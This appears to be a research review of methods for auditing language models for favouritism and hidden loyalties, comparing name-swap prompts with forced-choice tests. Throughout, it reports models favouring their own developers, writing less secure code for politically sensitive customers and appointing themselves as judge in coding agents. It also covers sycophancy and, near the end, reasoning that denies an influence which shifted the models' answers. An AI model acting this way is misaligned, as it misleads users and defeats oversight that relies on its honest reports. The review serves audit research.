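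A model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to how unequally it refuses across countries. GPT-OSS 120B, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen3.5 122B each refused 20% to 22% of the conflict and tension prompts outright, but the share of pairs in which they refused for only one country was 3.8%, 7.9% and 18.0%, respectively. If a model refused 21% of prompts at random, about 33% of pairs would contain exactly one refusal (2 × 0.21 × 0.79). GPT-OSS's 3.8% is so far below this that its refusals must depend almost entirely on the scenario and the task, not on which country is the aggressor. Those matching refusals also partly explain its low inconsistency score.

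The one-sided rates do not show which actor benefits. A model could refuse only when Russia is the aggressor in half of these pairs, and only when Ukraine is the aggressor in the other half. Its one-sided rate would be high, but it would refuse equally often for both countries. An auditor looking for a loyalty also needs the refusal rate for each actor in each role.

### What a name brings with it

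Swapping two names can also change how plausible a scenario is. When Saudi Arabia dropped the 2,000-pound bomb and the victims were from Yemen, Qwen3.5 397B answered without disputing the account. When Yemen dropped it, the model's answer began with an objection that Yemen's forces have no such capability, then reached the same legal conclusion. The objection may well be accurate, but it still helps Yemen by giving the reader a reason to doubt that the attack happened.

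To find out how much of the disparity arises this way, the researchers told the models to assume all the stated facts were accurate. Inconsistency scores fell by 1.08 points for Qwen3.5 122B, 0.58 for Qwen3.5 397B and 0.43 for MiniMax M2.7. The researchers also moved the scenarios from the future to 2023, a year the training data cover, so that a model could more easily recognise an invented attack as false. Scores then rose by 1.19 points for Qwen3.5 397B and 0.68 for MiniMax. Across all the models and both experiments, changes in the score had a correlation of 0.90 with changes in the share of one-sided premise rejections.

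To test whether a model favours a country, an auditor should tell the model to accept the stated facts, which removes one reason for unequal answers other than favouritism. The auditor should leave that instruction out if the aim is to measure what users actually receive.

A model's answers also differ when only the wording of a prompt changes. The researchers reworded the opening line of some prompts, kept the countries in the same roles, and scored how much the new answers differed from the old ones. The average difference was 2.54 points on conflict and tension items, compared with 3.78 when they swapped the countries. About two thirds of the apparent inconsistency was therefore unrelated to the countries. The swap added 1.24 points on these items and 0.57 on the controls. Without this baseline, an auditor would attribute all 3.78 points to the countries' names.

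The judge can introduce its own bias. According to the judge, the models' answers tended to favour Israel over Iran, Ukraine over Russia, and the United States over China. The researchers then hid the countries' identities from the judge for a small subset of the pairs. Among the pairs with a clear direction, the share that favoured the United States over China fell from 79% to 54%. Either the judge was biased for or against particular countries, or hiding the names removed information it needed to assess the answers properly.

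A forced-choice question would not need this judge, because the answer is a name. But the obvious version is to describe both bombings in one prompt and ask which is worse, and that would show the model that the two accounts are identical. A sensible model would treat them as equal, and could still mention genocide for only one of two countries when it writes about each separately. Forced choice might have helped with the severity ratings, because their median was 10 out of 10, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

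### Reporting refusals alongside content

*Poli-Bias* could distinguish refusals from analysis because its judge received both answers in a pair. Most scoring tools score one reply at a time, and Kashif and colleagues argue that no such tool can detect unequal refusal, however accurate it is. In their audit, none of the seven scoring tools correctly identified that Llama 3.1 8B refused North Korean prompts about twice as often as American ones.

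The word lists failed for the reasons described earlier, and a classifier trained on toxic comments flagged none of the 154 refusals. Of the four language models used as judges, two Gemma models flagged most replies of any kind, and a Mistral model flagged almost no refusals. The Llama judge came closest, flagging 17 refusals and, in 10 of them, describing the refusal itself as a harm. But it explained refusals of American prompts in the same way, and because it was given only one reply at a time, it could not determine which group the audited model refused more often.

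This is why Kashif and colleagues want audits to report refusal rates separately from bias scores, a design they call a two-channel audit. The refusal rates also show how much evidence each bias score is based on. On the prompts about actions, Llama answered 27 of 60 American prompts but only 2 of 60 North Korean ones. A score for North Koreans would come from just two replies, which a reader could not tell from the score alone.

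Their third category covers replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer. When Llama answered questions about feelings, it used a disclaimer in similar proportions of its American answers (18 of 40) and its North Korean ones (7 of 17), so its unequal treatment there was in whether it answered at all. Gemma and Mistral never refused, but they used disclaimers in 10 of 120 American answers and only 1 of 120 North Korean ones.

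The study shows that this kind of disparity can exist and that the usual tools can miss it. It doesn't show how common the disparity is, because only one of the three small models refused anything and the prompts were designed to bring out bias.

A forced choice would not show whether the refusals came from hostility or from caution about sanctions, because a model could name the American just to avoid the legal risk. Kashif and colleagues suggest repeating the test on groups without this confound. Comparing North Koreans with people from another heavily sanctioned country would also help, whether the auditor uses separate prompts or a forced choice.

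Larger models also refuse unevenly. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* inserted 41 demographic groups into 800 requests for harmful text and counted refusals, partial refusals and compliance separately. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B all refused requests about Mexicans more often than those about most other nationalities, and were among the least likely to refuse when the target was American, Canadian or French. The automated classification was reliable for full refusals but much less reliable for telling partial refusals from compliance. Separate prompts are the natural way to find out which groups get less protection, because a model ought to refuse all of these requests and forcing it to choose between two groups would make no sense.

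Unequal refusals may also depend on particular words. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 harmless sentence-completion prompts in English, including 17.8% of those about a "Black person", and none of the equivalent prompts in Swahili. A general aversion to a group would probably appear in both languages, so a learned sensitivity to certain English phrases is a more likely explanation. An auditor can easily test for this by asking the same questions in a second language.

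### Refusal as the outcome

Some auditors study only whether the model helps, not the content of its answers. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests from users who wanted to gain power, reduce someone else's power, or take that power for themselves. Half of the models were from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The researchers gave the user and the person affected different nationalities, then swapped them. They also included control requests that shifted nobody's power but that models often refuse for other reasons.

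In the main comparison, the United States and its allies were on one side and China and its allies on the other. Reversing the nationalities changed the average refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points for any type of request. A comparison of averages can miss a pattern in individual prompts, however, so Martorell and colleagues also counted the prompts whose outcome changed:

direction of disagreement = (b − c) ÷ (b + c)

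Here b is the number of prompts where the reversal turned help into a refusal, and c is the number where it turned a refusal into help. Suppose the reversal adds 55 refusals in 1,000 prompts and removes 45. The refusal rate rises by one percentage point, but the direction of disagreement is 10 ÷ 100, or 0.10. A value of zero would mean that the two kinds of change were equally common.

On requests that shifted power, the models' values were on average 0.14 further from zero than chance would produce. On the control requests, the researchers found no bias beyond chance. The odds of a refusal were 16% lower when a user from elsewhere wanted to take power from an American than when the roles were reversed. When nobody would lose power, the models instead refused American users slightly less than users from elsewhere.

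These patterns were similar in American and Chinese models, so they do not look like loyalty to a developer's home country. General caution about nationality does not fit well either, because it should also have appeared in the control requests. More likely, the models have learned associations about which countries abuse power, though the experiment did not test this. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and each received every prompt only once.

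Real users make requests on their own and don't compete for an answer, whereas a forced-choice question could require the model to pick which of two users deserves help. If a model helps one user and refuses the other, it treats them unequally, and an auditor can observe this only by testing each user's request separately.

### Models and the companies that made them

Invented scenarios let an auditor hold the facts constant, but they cannot show how a model handles an actor's real record. To examine this, Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 models, three from each company, using 25 prompt templates. The templates included questions about whether the story was accurate, how it reflected on the chief executive, and whether the user should boycott the company.

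Judge models scored each answer's language, content and completeness from 1 to 5, with no information about which model had written it. Higher scores meant the answer was more favourable to the company in the story. The answer's overall score was the average of the three.

Some of the stories are much worse than others. If OpenAI's models are kinder about OpenAI than about xAI, the reason may be that OpenAI's stories are milder. Finke and Casper allowed for this with a statistical model:

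score = μ + α(model) + β(story) + γ(judge) + ν(template) + θ(company) × χ + error

μ is the overall average. α captures how favourable a model is towards every company, and β how favourably all the models discuss a particular story. γ and ν do the same for lenient judges and for templates that invite kinder answers. χ is +½ if the story is about the company that made the model and −½ if it is not. θ is therefore an interaction: the additional favour that a company's models show towards that company.

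In a simplified case, θ is a difference between two differences. Suppose OpenAI's models average 2.6 on stories about OpenAI and 2.2 on other stories, a difference of 0.4. If other companies' models show a difference of 0.3 between the same two sets of stories, the stories account for 0.3 and the remaining 0.1 is partiality. Finke and Casper rescaled θ so that 1 represents the largest possible difference, which is four points on the five-point scale. A difference of 0.1 points is therefore a θ of 0.025.

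| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

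The evidence of partiality is very strong for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. Finke and Casper randomly reshuffled the unexplained part of the scores a million times, and almost none of the reshuffles produced effects as large as those for these four companies. The effects are small, and a user would be unlikely to notice them in a single conversation, especially with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Grok 4.20 had the highest value of any model, at 0.183. At all four companies, the newest and most capable model was the least partial, which could mean that partiality is declining or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

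The judges had no category for refusals and scored every reply from 1 to 5. For most templates, the scoring guide gave a mixed or balanced answer a 3 for content, so a reply that declined to take a side would probably get about that. Claude Opus 4.7 once declined to tell a user whether to boycott Anthropic, citing an "obvious conflict of interest", which is arguably the most honest reply it could give. But if the model recommended boycotting other companies over similar stories, declining to answer about Anthropic would count as partiality under this scoring.

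Refusals cannot explain the main findings, though. Finke and Casper searched for them by keyword and found few, all from Anthropic's models. In most of these, the model discussed the story but did not commit to one side. Refusals therefore had little or no effect on the estimates for the other three companies. If each refusal raised a reply's score by a full point, or 0.25 on the rescaled measure, refusals would have to make up about 19% of the replies about Anthropic to produce its estimate of 0.047.

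Doubts about the story were much more common. In a keyword search, Anthropic's models appeared to question whether the story was real in 22% of their replies about Anthropic and 9% of their replies about other companies. This resembles the one-sided premise rejections in *Poli-Bias*, and it directly affects some of the scores, because an answer that calls a story inaccurate gets a high mark for content on the templates about accuracy. Adjusting for whether the events took place after the models' training data ended, which might have caused the doubts, lowered Anthropic's estimate only from 0.047 to 0.045.

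Six of the 25 templates tell the model to commit to a single answer, for example on whether the company should replace its leadership. They apply some of the same pressure as forced choice, although they name only one company. The term ν removes general differences between templates in how favourable the answers are, but θ is a single average over all 25, so the published estimates cannot show whether these six bring out more partiality. An auditor could find out by letting θ take a different value for the six.

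There is one hint that these six templates matter. For each of the four partial companies, Finke and Casper printed the answer from its newest model that was most unexpectedly favourable to the company, and all four answers came from these templates. If the template made no difference, the chance of this would be about 0.3%. But a model that has to commit will probably give more extreme answers in both directions, so the most extreme examples could come from these templates even if average partiality is no higher.

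A forced-choice version could describe two comparable scandals, ask which company behaved worse, and then swap the companies' names. This would show whether partiality is strong enough to change a verdict. It would not detect softer language or omitted details, which account for two of the three scores. Neither method can show whether a company intended the partiality. Partiality could be a secret loyalty only if it were deliberate, and Finke and Casper point out that it could also be a by-product of training on a company's own documents or something the model developed without anyone's direction.

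### Ratings of world leaders

In a simpler kind of audit, the model gives each actor a rating. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had four models rate six world leaders in March 2025, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable), on their handling of the domestic economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

Chang and colleagues distinguish "absolute bias", a difference between one model's ratings of different leaders, from "relative bias", a difference between models' ratings of the same leader. Confusingly, their "absolute bias" is the relative preference that a forced choice measures.

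DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral did, but consistently lower than Emmanuel Macron. If an auditor had forced it to choose between the two leaders, it would probably have picked Macron, and the auditor might have concluded that it did not favour Xi. An auditor can see that DeepSeek is unusually favourable to Xi only by asking other models the same question. This is true of both forced choices and ratings, and is a good reason to run any audit on several models.

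Chang and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they handled replies without a rating. If a model declined to rate a leader in some runs, the average covers only the other runs. A forced choice would at least have prevented the model from skipping one leader while rating the others.

A harder problem for audits that ask about one actor at a time is telling apart two sources of bias. A model can absorb an attitude from its training data, for example because most English-language articles about a leader are critical. It can also have guardrails, which are rules or training that restrict what it may say. Either could produce the same rating.

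DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English, and the ratings of GPT-4o, an American model, varied between languages in much the same way. Because models from two countries share this pattern, it is more likely to come from what people write in each language than from a rule in one of the models. But GPT-4o still rated Xi much lower than DeepSeek did, and shared data cannot explain that difference.

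Chang and colleagues looked for guardrails more directly. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourable to be towards a leader, then measured how far the models agreed with false claims about that leader. The models agreed more with flattering claims when told to be more favourable. If only attitude mattered, they should also have agreed less with damaging claims. DeepSeek generally did, but its disagreement with damaging claims about Xi and Macron stayed about the same whatever its assigned attitude. A guardrail that blocks such claims would explain this. However, the claim about Macron concerned his wife's gender, so DeepSeek may have been avoiding that subject rather than protecting him.

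When DeepSeek rated Xi, its intermediate reasoning also mentioned avoiding comment on China's domestic policies. Chang and colleagues take this as direct evidence of a guardrail. It is good evidence that the model avoids the subject, but weaker evidence that anyone wrote an explicit rule, because a model can learn both the avoidance and the reasoning from examples. A forced-choice question would not identify the cause either, since DeepSeek might pick Xi over another leader because of what it had read or because it had learned never to rank Xi last.

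### Comparing name swaps with forced choice

Few studies have used both single-actor questions and forced choice on the same material. Marcuzzi and colleagues did so for social groups and found larger differences under forced choice. They conclude that comparison brings out latent discrimination, but part of the increase may be an arithmetic effect.

Suppose a model answers "yes" about an actor more often the higher the actor's score, u, and less often the stricter its general standard, c:

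log-odds of "yes" about A = u(A) − c

log-odds of "yes" about B = u(B) − c

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves u(A) − u(B), which in the Bradley-Terry model is also the log-odds of choosing A over B. A model that says "yes" to 98% of questions about A and 96% of those about B should therefore choose A about 67% of the time when it has to pick one, and so should a model that says "yes" to 60% and 42%. Both models have the same underlying preference, but the gap between "yes" rates on separate questions is 2 percentage points for the first and 18 for the second.

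An auditor who has run both tests can use this calculation as a check, although it is not a published method. If the forced-choice share is close to the prediction, the comparison has only magnified an existing difference. If the share is much higher, either comparing the names has added to the difference or the model applies different standards to the two names. The calculation could even explain why Llama 3.1 70B strongly preferred women almost exclusively in direct comparisons, if it answered "yes" for nearly every candidate of either sex when asked about them separately.

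Asking about one actor at a time can produce a larger gap than forced choice. In a benchmark about who is likely to have made a toxic statement, the models singled out White people more strongly when asked about each race separately than when asked to compare two.

Forced choice can also create a disparity that other measures do not support. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés that differed only in a final section that suggested an Anglo, Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese or First Nations background, or none. When nine models had to choose between résumés, the ratio of selection rates relative to Anglo candidates was 0.39, which would suggest severe discrimination, but the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time. When the models scored each résumé separately,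 any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

The separate questions also had a weakness, because most of the models recommended every candidate for the shortlist, so their recommendations could not have revealed any preference. Finding no gap between candidates is informative only if the model could have shown one. An auditor can check this by including some clearly weaker candidates.

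The two methods therefore miss different things:

| What the model does | Separate prompts | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses or disputes the facts more often for B | Show it, if the auditor keeps refusals as an outcome | Hides it, because a refusal covers both actors |
| Describes A more gently or leaves out its faults | Show it, if a judge compares the answers | Hides it, because the answer is only a name |
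| Approves of both but leans towards A | Often hide it, because both answers are "yes" | Shows it |
| Favours A and B equally over everyone else | Show it, if the auditor compares them with other actors | Hides it, unless the auditor adds other actors |
| Has no preference | Show small differences that rewording would also produce | May show an order effect or a habit of breaking ties |

In the earlier example, A received favourable answers to 72% of prompts and B to 36%. A forced choice between them might show an even split. The auditor could then report that the model is less helpful to users who ask about B, but shows no sign that it would recommend A over B. If the forced choice instead favoured A, the refusals would look less like caution about a topic, and the auditor would have reason to test whether the model also favours A in tasks where nobody asks it to compare companies.

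## Behaviours in which the model does not name an actor

A model can favour a company without ever saying which company it prefers. It might give a more optimistic forecast to someone who plans to invest in that company, or write software that depends on that company's services. Other behaviours that worry auditors, such as flattery, favour no company at all. A forced choice would measure something different in each situation:

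| Behaviour | Example | Can an auditor build a forced choice? | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt mentions an actor, but the answer is a number, a piece of code or a task result | A forecast that changes with the company the user might invest in | Yes | The model's opinion of two actors, not the change in its work |
| The output benefits an actor, though nobody asked for a comparison | Code that relies on the developer's own cloud service | Yes | What the model picks when it sees the alternatives, not its default |
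| No actor is involved | Flattery, or insecure code for everyone | Only by inventing a second party | Unequal treatment, not the flattery or carelessness itself |

### Answers that change with a name in the prompt

Betley and colleagues, who ran the bitcoin experiment described earlier, also asked models for forecasts. In each prompt, the user says they might invest in a particular company, hoping it will be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop in the next five years. A lower probability makes the investment look better. The researchers used six companies and three wordings, and collected 1,000 answers from each model for every combination.

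The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's average probability when the user mentioned the model's own developer and its average for the other five companies. A negative difference is favourable to the developer.

| Model | Plain wording | Formal wording | Casual wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 | −8.1 | −6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 |
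| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.1 | −3.5 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.7 | +1.3 | +0.5 |

The Claude models gave lower probabilities for Anthropic, their developer. The GPT models showed no consistent difference, and Gemini's answers were slightly more pessimistic when the user mentioned Google.

An auditor could ask Claude whether Anthropic or OpenAI is the better investment, but Claude could pick OpenAI and still bias the forecast it gives to people who invest in Anthropic. Asking which investment makes the bubble less likely to pop would not work either, because a sensible model would correctly reply that one person's plans make no difference to the bubble.

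A critic who reanalysed the released data objected that Claude is not the only model to treat Anthropic differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave its lowest estimate when the user mentioned Anthropic. Compared with a prompt that named no company, its estimate fell by most of the amount that Claude Opus 4.8's did. Google makes Gemini, so loyalty to its own developer cannot explain that fall. To isolate Claude's favouritism, an auditor would need a double comparison like Finke and Casper's, but with a disinterested reference model. If mentioning Anthropic lowers Claude's estimate by 6 points and the reference model's by 4, only 2 points are specific to Claude.

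In reply, one of the researchers said that Gemini's reasoning often weighed the prospects of the company the user mentioned, which could explain all of Gemini's bias but not Claude's. But that analysis covered Gemini's answers about Google, so it does not explain why Gemini's estimate fell for Anthropic. The researcher also pointed to other tasks in the study where the company is more clearly irrelevant.

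The critic's other objection was that the study's narrow confidence intervals apply only to the three wordings it used. If we treat those wordings as a sample of the ways a user might ask, a simple t-test on the table's figures gives a 95% interval of −10.4 to −2.7 points for Opus 4.7. The intervals for Opus 4.8 (−7.9 to +1.6) and Opus 4.6 (−7.5 to +2.6) include zero. The researcher agreed that twenty wordings would have been better for measuring variation between wordings.

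One task mentioned in the reply is harder to reinterpret as a question about a particular company. In it, the user quotes a post by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, that tags an AI company, then asks how likely any company is to reach AGI through language models. Betley and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave probabilities 1.3 to 6.0 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, across all three wordings. This makes a pro-Anthropic bias more plausible in those two models, but the test still compares each model only with itself, so a reference model is still needed.

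Another task shows that a model can favour a company through the evidence it selects. The user has an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for research papers on whether interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. A forced choice between the two employers would not detect this selective citation, because it would measure the model's career advice.

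In one grading task, coding agents had to pick the best of four answers to each question. A single model had written all four, but the file attributed them to four different models at random, so an unbiased grader would pick each label 25% of the time. On everyday questions, Claude Opus 4.7 chose answers labelled as Claude Opus 3's more often than those labelled as GPT-4o's. Yet when the researchers asked it to rate how well each model would do on such questions, it rated GPT-4o higher. An auditor who relied on those ratings would have predicted the opposite preference.

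The grading task also needs a reference model. A grader based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured answers labelled as Anthropic's too, though it had no obvious stake in the result. Some of Claude's preference for those labels may therefore come from associations that models share.

### Code for politically sensitive groups

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike measured the quality of code. It gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 50 coding tasks and added details about the customer that were irrelevant to the tasks to the model's system prompt. Another language model judged whether each program had serious security flaws, and agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85.

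DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when given no details about the customer, and 27.2% of the time when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, a relative increase of 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence on its own than it may appear. If each rate comes from 250 independent replies (50 tasks, five times each), the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 1 to 16 percentage points. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the system prompt, so about six would differ significantly from the baseline by chance. The effects appeared for several subjects that are sensitive in China, which is more persuasive.

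Refusals complicate this result as well. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the program in detail, while Western models almost always complied. The security of its code for Falun Gong can therefore be judged only from the tasks it accepted. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) shows that this can mislead. DeepSeek R1 wrote code for only 43% of prompts, and automated scanners flagged 1.8% of it, compared with 11.6% to 16.1% for the models that always wrote code. Nearly all the flags came from three of the nine kinds of task, so a model could look much safer by skipping those three.

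In SecDrift, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran also tested whether mentioning a critical industry, such as nuclear power or healthcare, changed the security of models' code, and found no significant effect. A placebo test with online shops and online education gave almost the same flag rate as the critical industries (10.5% and 11.4%). An auditor of DeepSeek could similarly add customers from regions and religious groups that are not politically sensitive in China. If the code got worse for those customers too, the extra detail would be a better explanation than politics.

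CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training on approved political values may have given their names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. An auditor could use a forced-choice question to ask whether a Tibetan or an American customer deserves more secure code, but the model would probably say that both deserve the same. To find the difference, the auditor has to have the model write the same program for each customer and test the code.

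### Defaults that appear while the model works

A user who asks for a program that stores files online may not care whose storage it uses. The model has to choose a provider anyway, and the choice can earn that provider money for years. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested whether models choose their own developer's services in 20 such situations, including file storage, translation and speech recognition. In each situation, several providers offered documented alternatives.

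The researchers compared ten models whose developers own or are closely tied to a provider with three controls from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no known ties to the providers in the study:

bias = share of the model's code that uses its own provider − share of the controls' code that uses that provider

The controls account for popularity. If every model uses Amazon's storage because most example code does, Amazon's own models get no extra score for doing the same. The researchers also recalculated the results with every possible subset of the three controls, and every significant bias remained positive.

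Each model first wrote single pieces of code in reply to a prompt. Most then worked as agents, using tools to build a ten-file project over many steps. The table shows the bias, in percentage points, for the four models with the clearest contrast.

| Model | Developer | Single reply | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
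| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Negative | +16.3 |

Six of the ten models showed a significant bias in single replies, and the bias grew significantly in six of the seven affiliated models that also worked as agents. In single replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google's services less often than the controls did, but as an agent it used them more often. An auditor who tested only single replies would have concluded that it did not favour Google.

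Part of the increase could come from planning ten files together, since using one provider throughout makes sense. Catal and colleagues tested this by having three of the models write all ten files in one reply, without tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash then used Google's services 43.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% as an agent. The figures for GPT-5.4 Mini were much closer, at 37.9% in one reply and 43.5% as an agent, so planning the files together may explain more of its behaviour.

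Early choices also carried over into later files that had no technical need for the same provider. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, it used Google for 90.3% of the later, unrelated work. Some persistence is normal, but of the five models that the researchers could compare with controls, four persisted 30 to 47 points more than the controls. A question about which provider is better cannot measure this, because there is no earlier file for the model to follow.

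Models sometimes replace a service that the user has already chosen. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) examined 571,057 replies to requests to debug, translate or otherwise work on existing code, and found that models did this in about 2% of them. In a test with human participants, 87% did not notice the replacement. The concern is whether the model respects the user's choice, and knowing which provider it prefers would not answer that.

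*The Quiet Bundling* reports experiments with two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex. When the agents graded code attributed at random to Claude, Codex or a human, neither showed a meaningful preference for its own company's work. But when they wrote a program that called an AI model, Claude used Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time.

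The researchers then described the rival's kit as faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched to it, but Claude still chose Anthropic's 88% of the time. A likely reason is that Claude Code, the software around the model, supplies a list of skills, one of which mentions building with Anthropic's kit. Claude's reasoning cited this as a reason to choose Anthropic. Without Claude Code, the same model chose Anthropic's kit only 22% of the time, and 16% when the researchers described the rival's as better.

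The two agents also had to appoint a model as judge in tasks such as certifying an election or arbitrating a contract. Claude appointed itself 92% of the time inside Claude Code, even when the prompt recommended a competitor, compared with 7% without Claude Code.

An auditor who asked the bare model "Which provider is better, Anthropic or OpenAI?" could therefore get a sincere and consistent answer that is weak evidence of what Claude Code builds. The auditor would need to test the product people use, with its standard instructions and tools, and count how often each provider appears in the finished code.

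The auditor could still force the choice during the work by telling the agent to use one of two listed providers. This is closer to the behaviour of concern, but it names the alternatives, which an ordinary request does not. In *The Quiet Bundling*, Codex appointed itself less often when the prompt listed the candidates, but Catal and colleagues found that listing providers did not consistently reduce bias. The effect of a list therefore seems to vary with the model and the task, so an auditor who wants to know the model's default choice should leave the list out.

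Neither study shows why the models choose as they do. Catal and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of intent. The bias they found could be a by-product of training, as could the partiality that Finke and Casper measured. In Claude Code, a description written to help the agent find its tools may have been enough to produce it.

### Behaviours with no second name

Some harmful behaviours, most clearly flattery, do not favour one actor over another. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured flattery in conversations about decisions by comparing how many considerations a chatbot gave for and against the user's initial leaning. A language model also rated the chatbot's flattery from 1 to 9, where 5 meant neither flattering nor critical. Neither measure requires a second person to compare with the user. As a check, the researchers told some chatbots to be more sycophantic,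 and the ratings rose as expected.

An auditor could invent a second person by asking whether the user's business plan or a friend's is better. Syco-bench, a set of sycophancy tests, includes a similar attribution-bias test, which *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes as measuring how much a model favours the user's idea over someone else's. But a model that calls both plans brilliant would show no bias on this test, even though it flatters everyone. *PARROT* (2025) reports correlations below 0.3 between Syco-bench's tests, so a model's score on one test explains less than 9% of the variation in another. The comparison with a second person apparently measures something largely separate from other kinds of sycophancy.

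A forced choice can instead offer two replies, one flattering and one neutral, as in the tests used in *A Few Bad Neurons*. These tests are still about flattery, but they measure which reply a model selects, and the model may write something different on its own.

Direct measurement needs a standard for how much agreement is too much, since users are often right. Human replies can provide that standard. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, including unsafe and unethical ones. The paper's own benchmark labels each user claim as valid or invalid, so the grader can distinguish deserved agreement from flattery. Checking only whether a model changes its answer after hearing the user's opinion is less reliable because, as *BASIL* (2025) points out, the opinion may contain real evidence that makes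 the change rational.

The auditor can also keep the task the same and change who benefits, as Slama and colleagues did with their reading test. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user had a bet with a friend. In one version, either the user or the friend would choose which charity got a donation, depending on which side of a threshold the estimate fell. Claude models shifted their estimates in the user's favour. The shift was smaller than when the bet decided whether money went to a good or a bad cause, so a wish to please the user may explain some, but probably not all, of that larger shift.

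Careless work is another behaviour that involves no choice between named actors. If a model writes insecure code for everyone, comparing two customers will show no difference, however dangerous the code is, so the auditor has to test the code itself. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, describes a benchmark called BaxBench that attacks finished web applications. The attacks succeeded on about half of the programs that otherwise worked correctly.

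Running real attacks is slower than scanning the code, but scanners can miss a lot. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran reviewed 90 programs from the kinds of task where their scanners had found nothing, and judged 24 of them vulnerable. The scanners missed 14 of 15 programs that would let an attacker insert malicious code into a web page. If the scanners miss the same flaws in every model's code, comparing models will not reveal those flaws.

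A model can also give a false account of its own reasoning. In the giraffe task, Betley and colleagues set the threshold at the model's median estimate when there was no bet, so about half of its estimates should fall on each side. They then told it that one side would send money to a good cause and the other to a bad one, and varied which was which. If p is the share of estimates on the good side, the smallest share of answers that the bet must have influenced is:

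influenced share = (p − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2p − 1

If 90 of 100 estimates land on the good side, the bet must have influenced at least 80 answers, because uninfluenced answers would split evenly and only 10 landed on the bad side. The researchers compared this figure with what the models wrote in their reasoning. If only 25 of the 90 mentioned a possible influence, at least 55 influenced answers did not disclose it.

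The influenced share was about 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 16% for GPT-5.6. In their reasoning, Gemini often acknowledged aiming for the good cause, while Claude often insisted that the estimate was honest. The models may not have been able to detect the influence, so a false denial is not necessarily a lie. The test compares what a model wrote about its answers with how those answers shifted, and the model does not choose between two actors.

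## Confirming a suspected principal and finding an unknown one

Forced choice cannot identify an actor the prompt does not name, so an auditor without a suspect can use it only by testing a list of candidates.

### Working through a list of candidates

Suppose the list has 1,000 candidates, and one of them is the model's principal. The candidates form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. Asking each of the four versions described earlier ten times per pair would take about 20 million prompts.

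The auditor does not need to test every pair. Comparing each candidate with the same panel of ten reference actors takes only 10,000 pairs and 400,000 prompts. This puts all the candidates on one scale, although that scale still has no zero point.

False leads are a bigger problem than the number of prompts. If the test wrongly flags 5% of the 999 candidates who are not the principal, it will flag about 50 of them. Even if it has an 80% chance of flagging the principal, the chance that a flagged candidate is the principal is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 50), or 1.6%.

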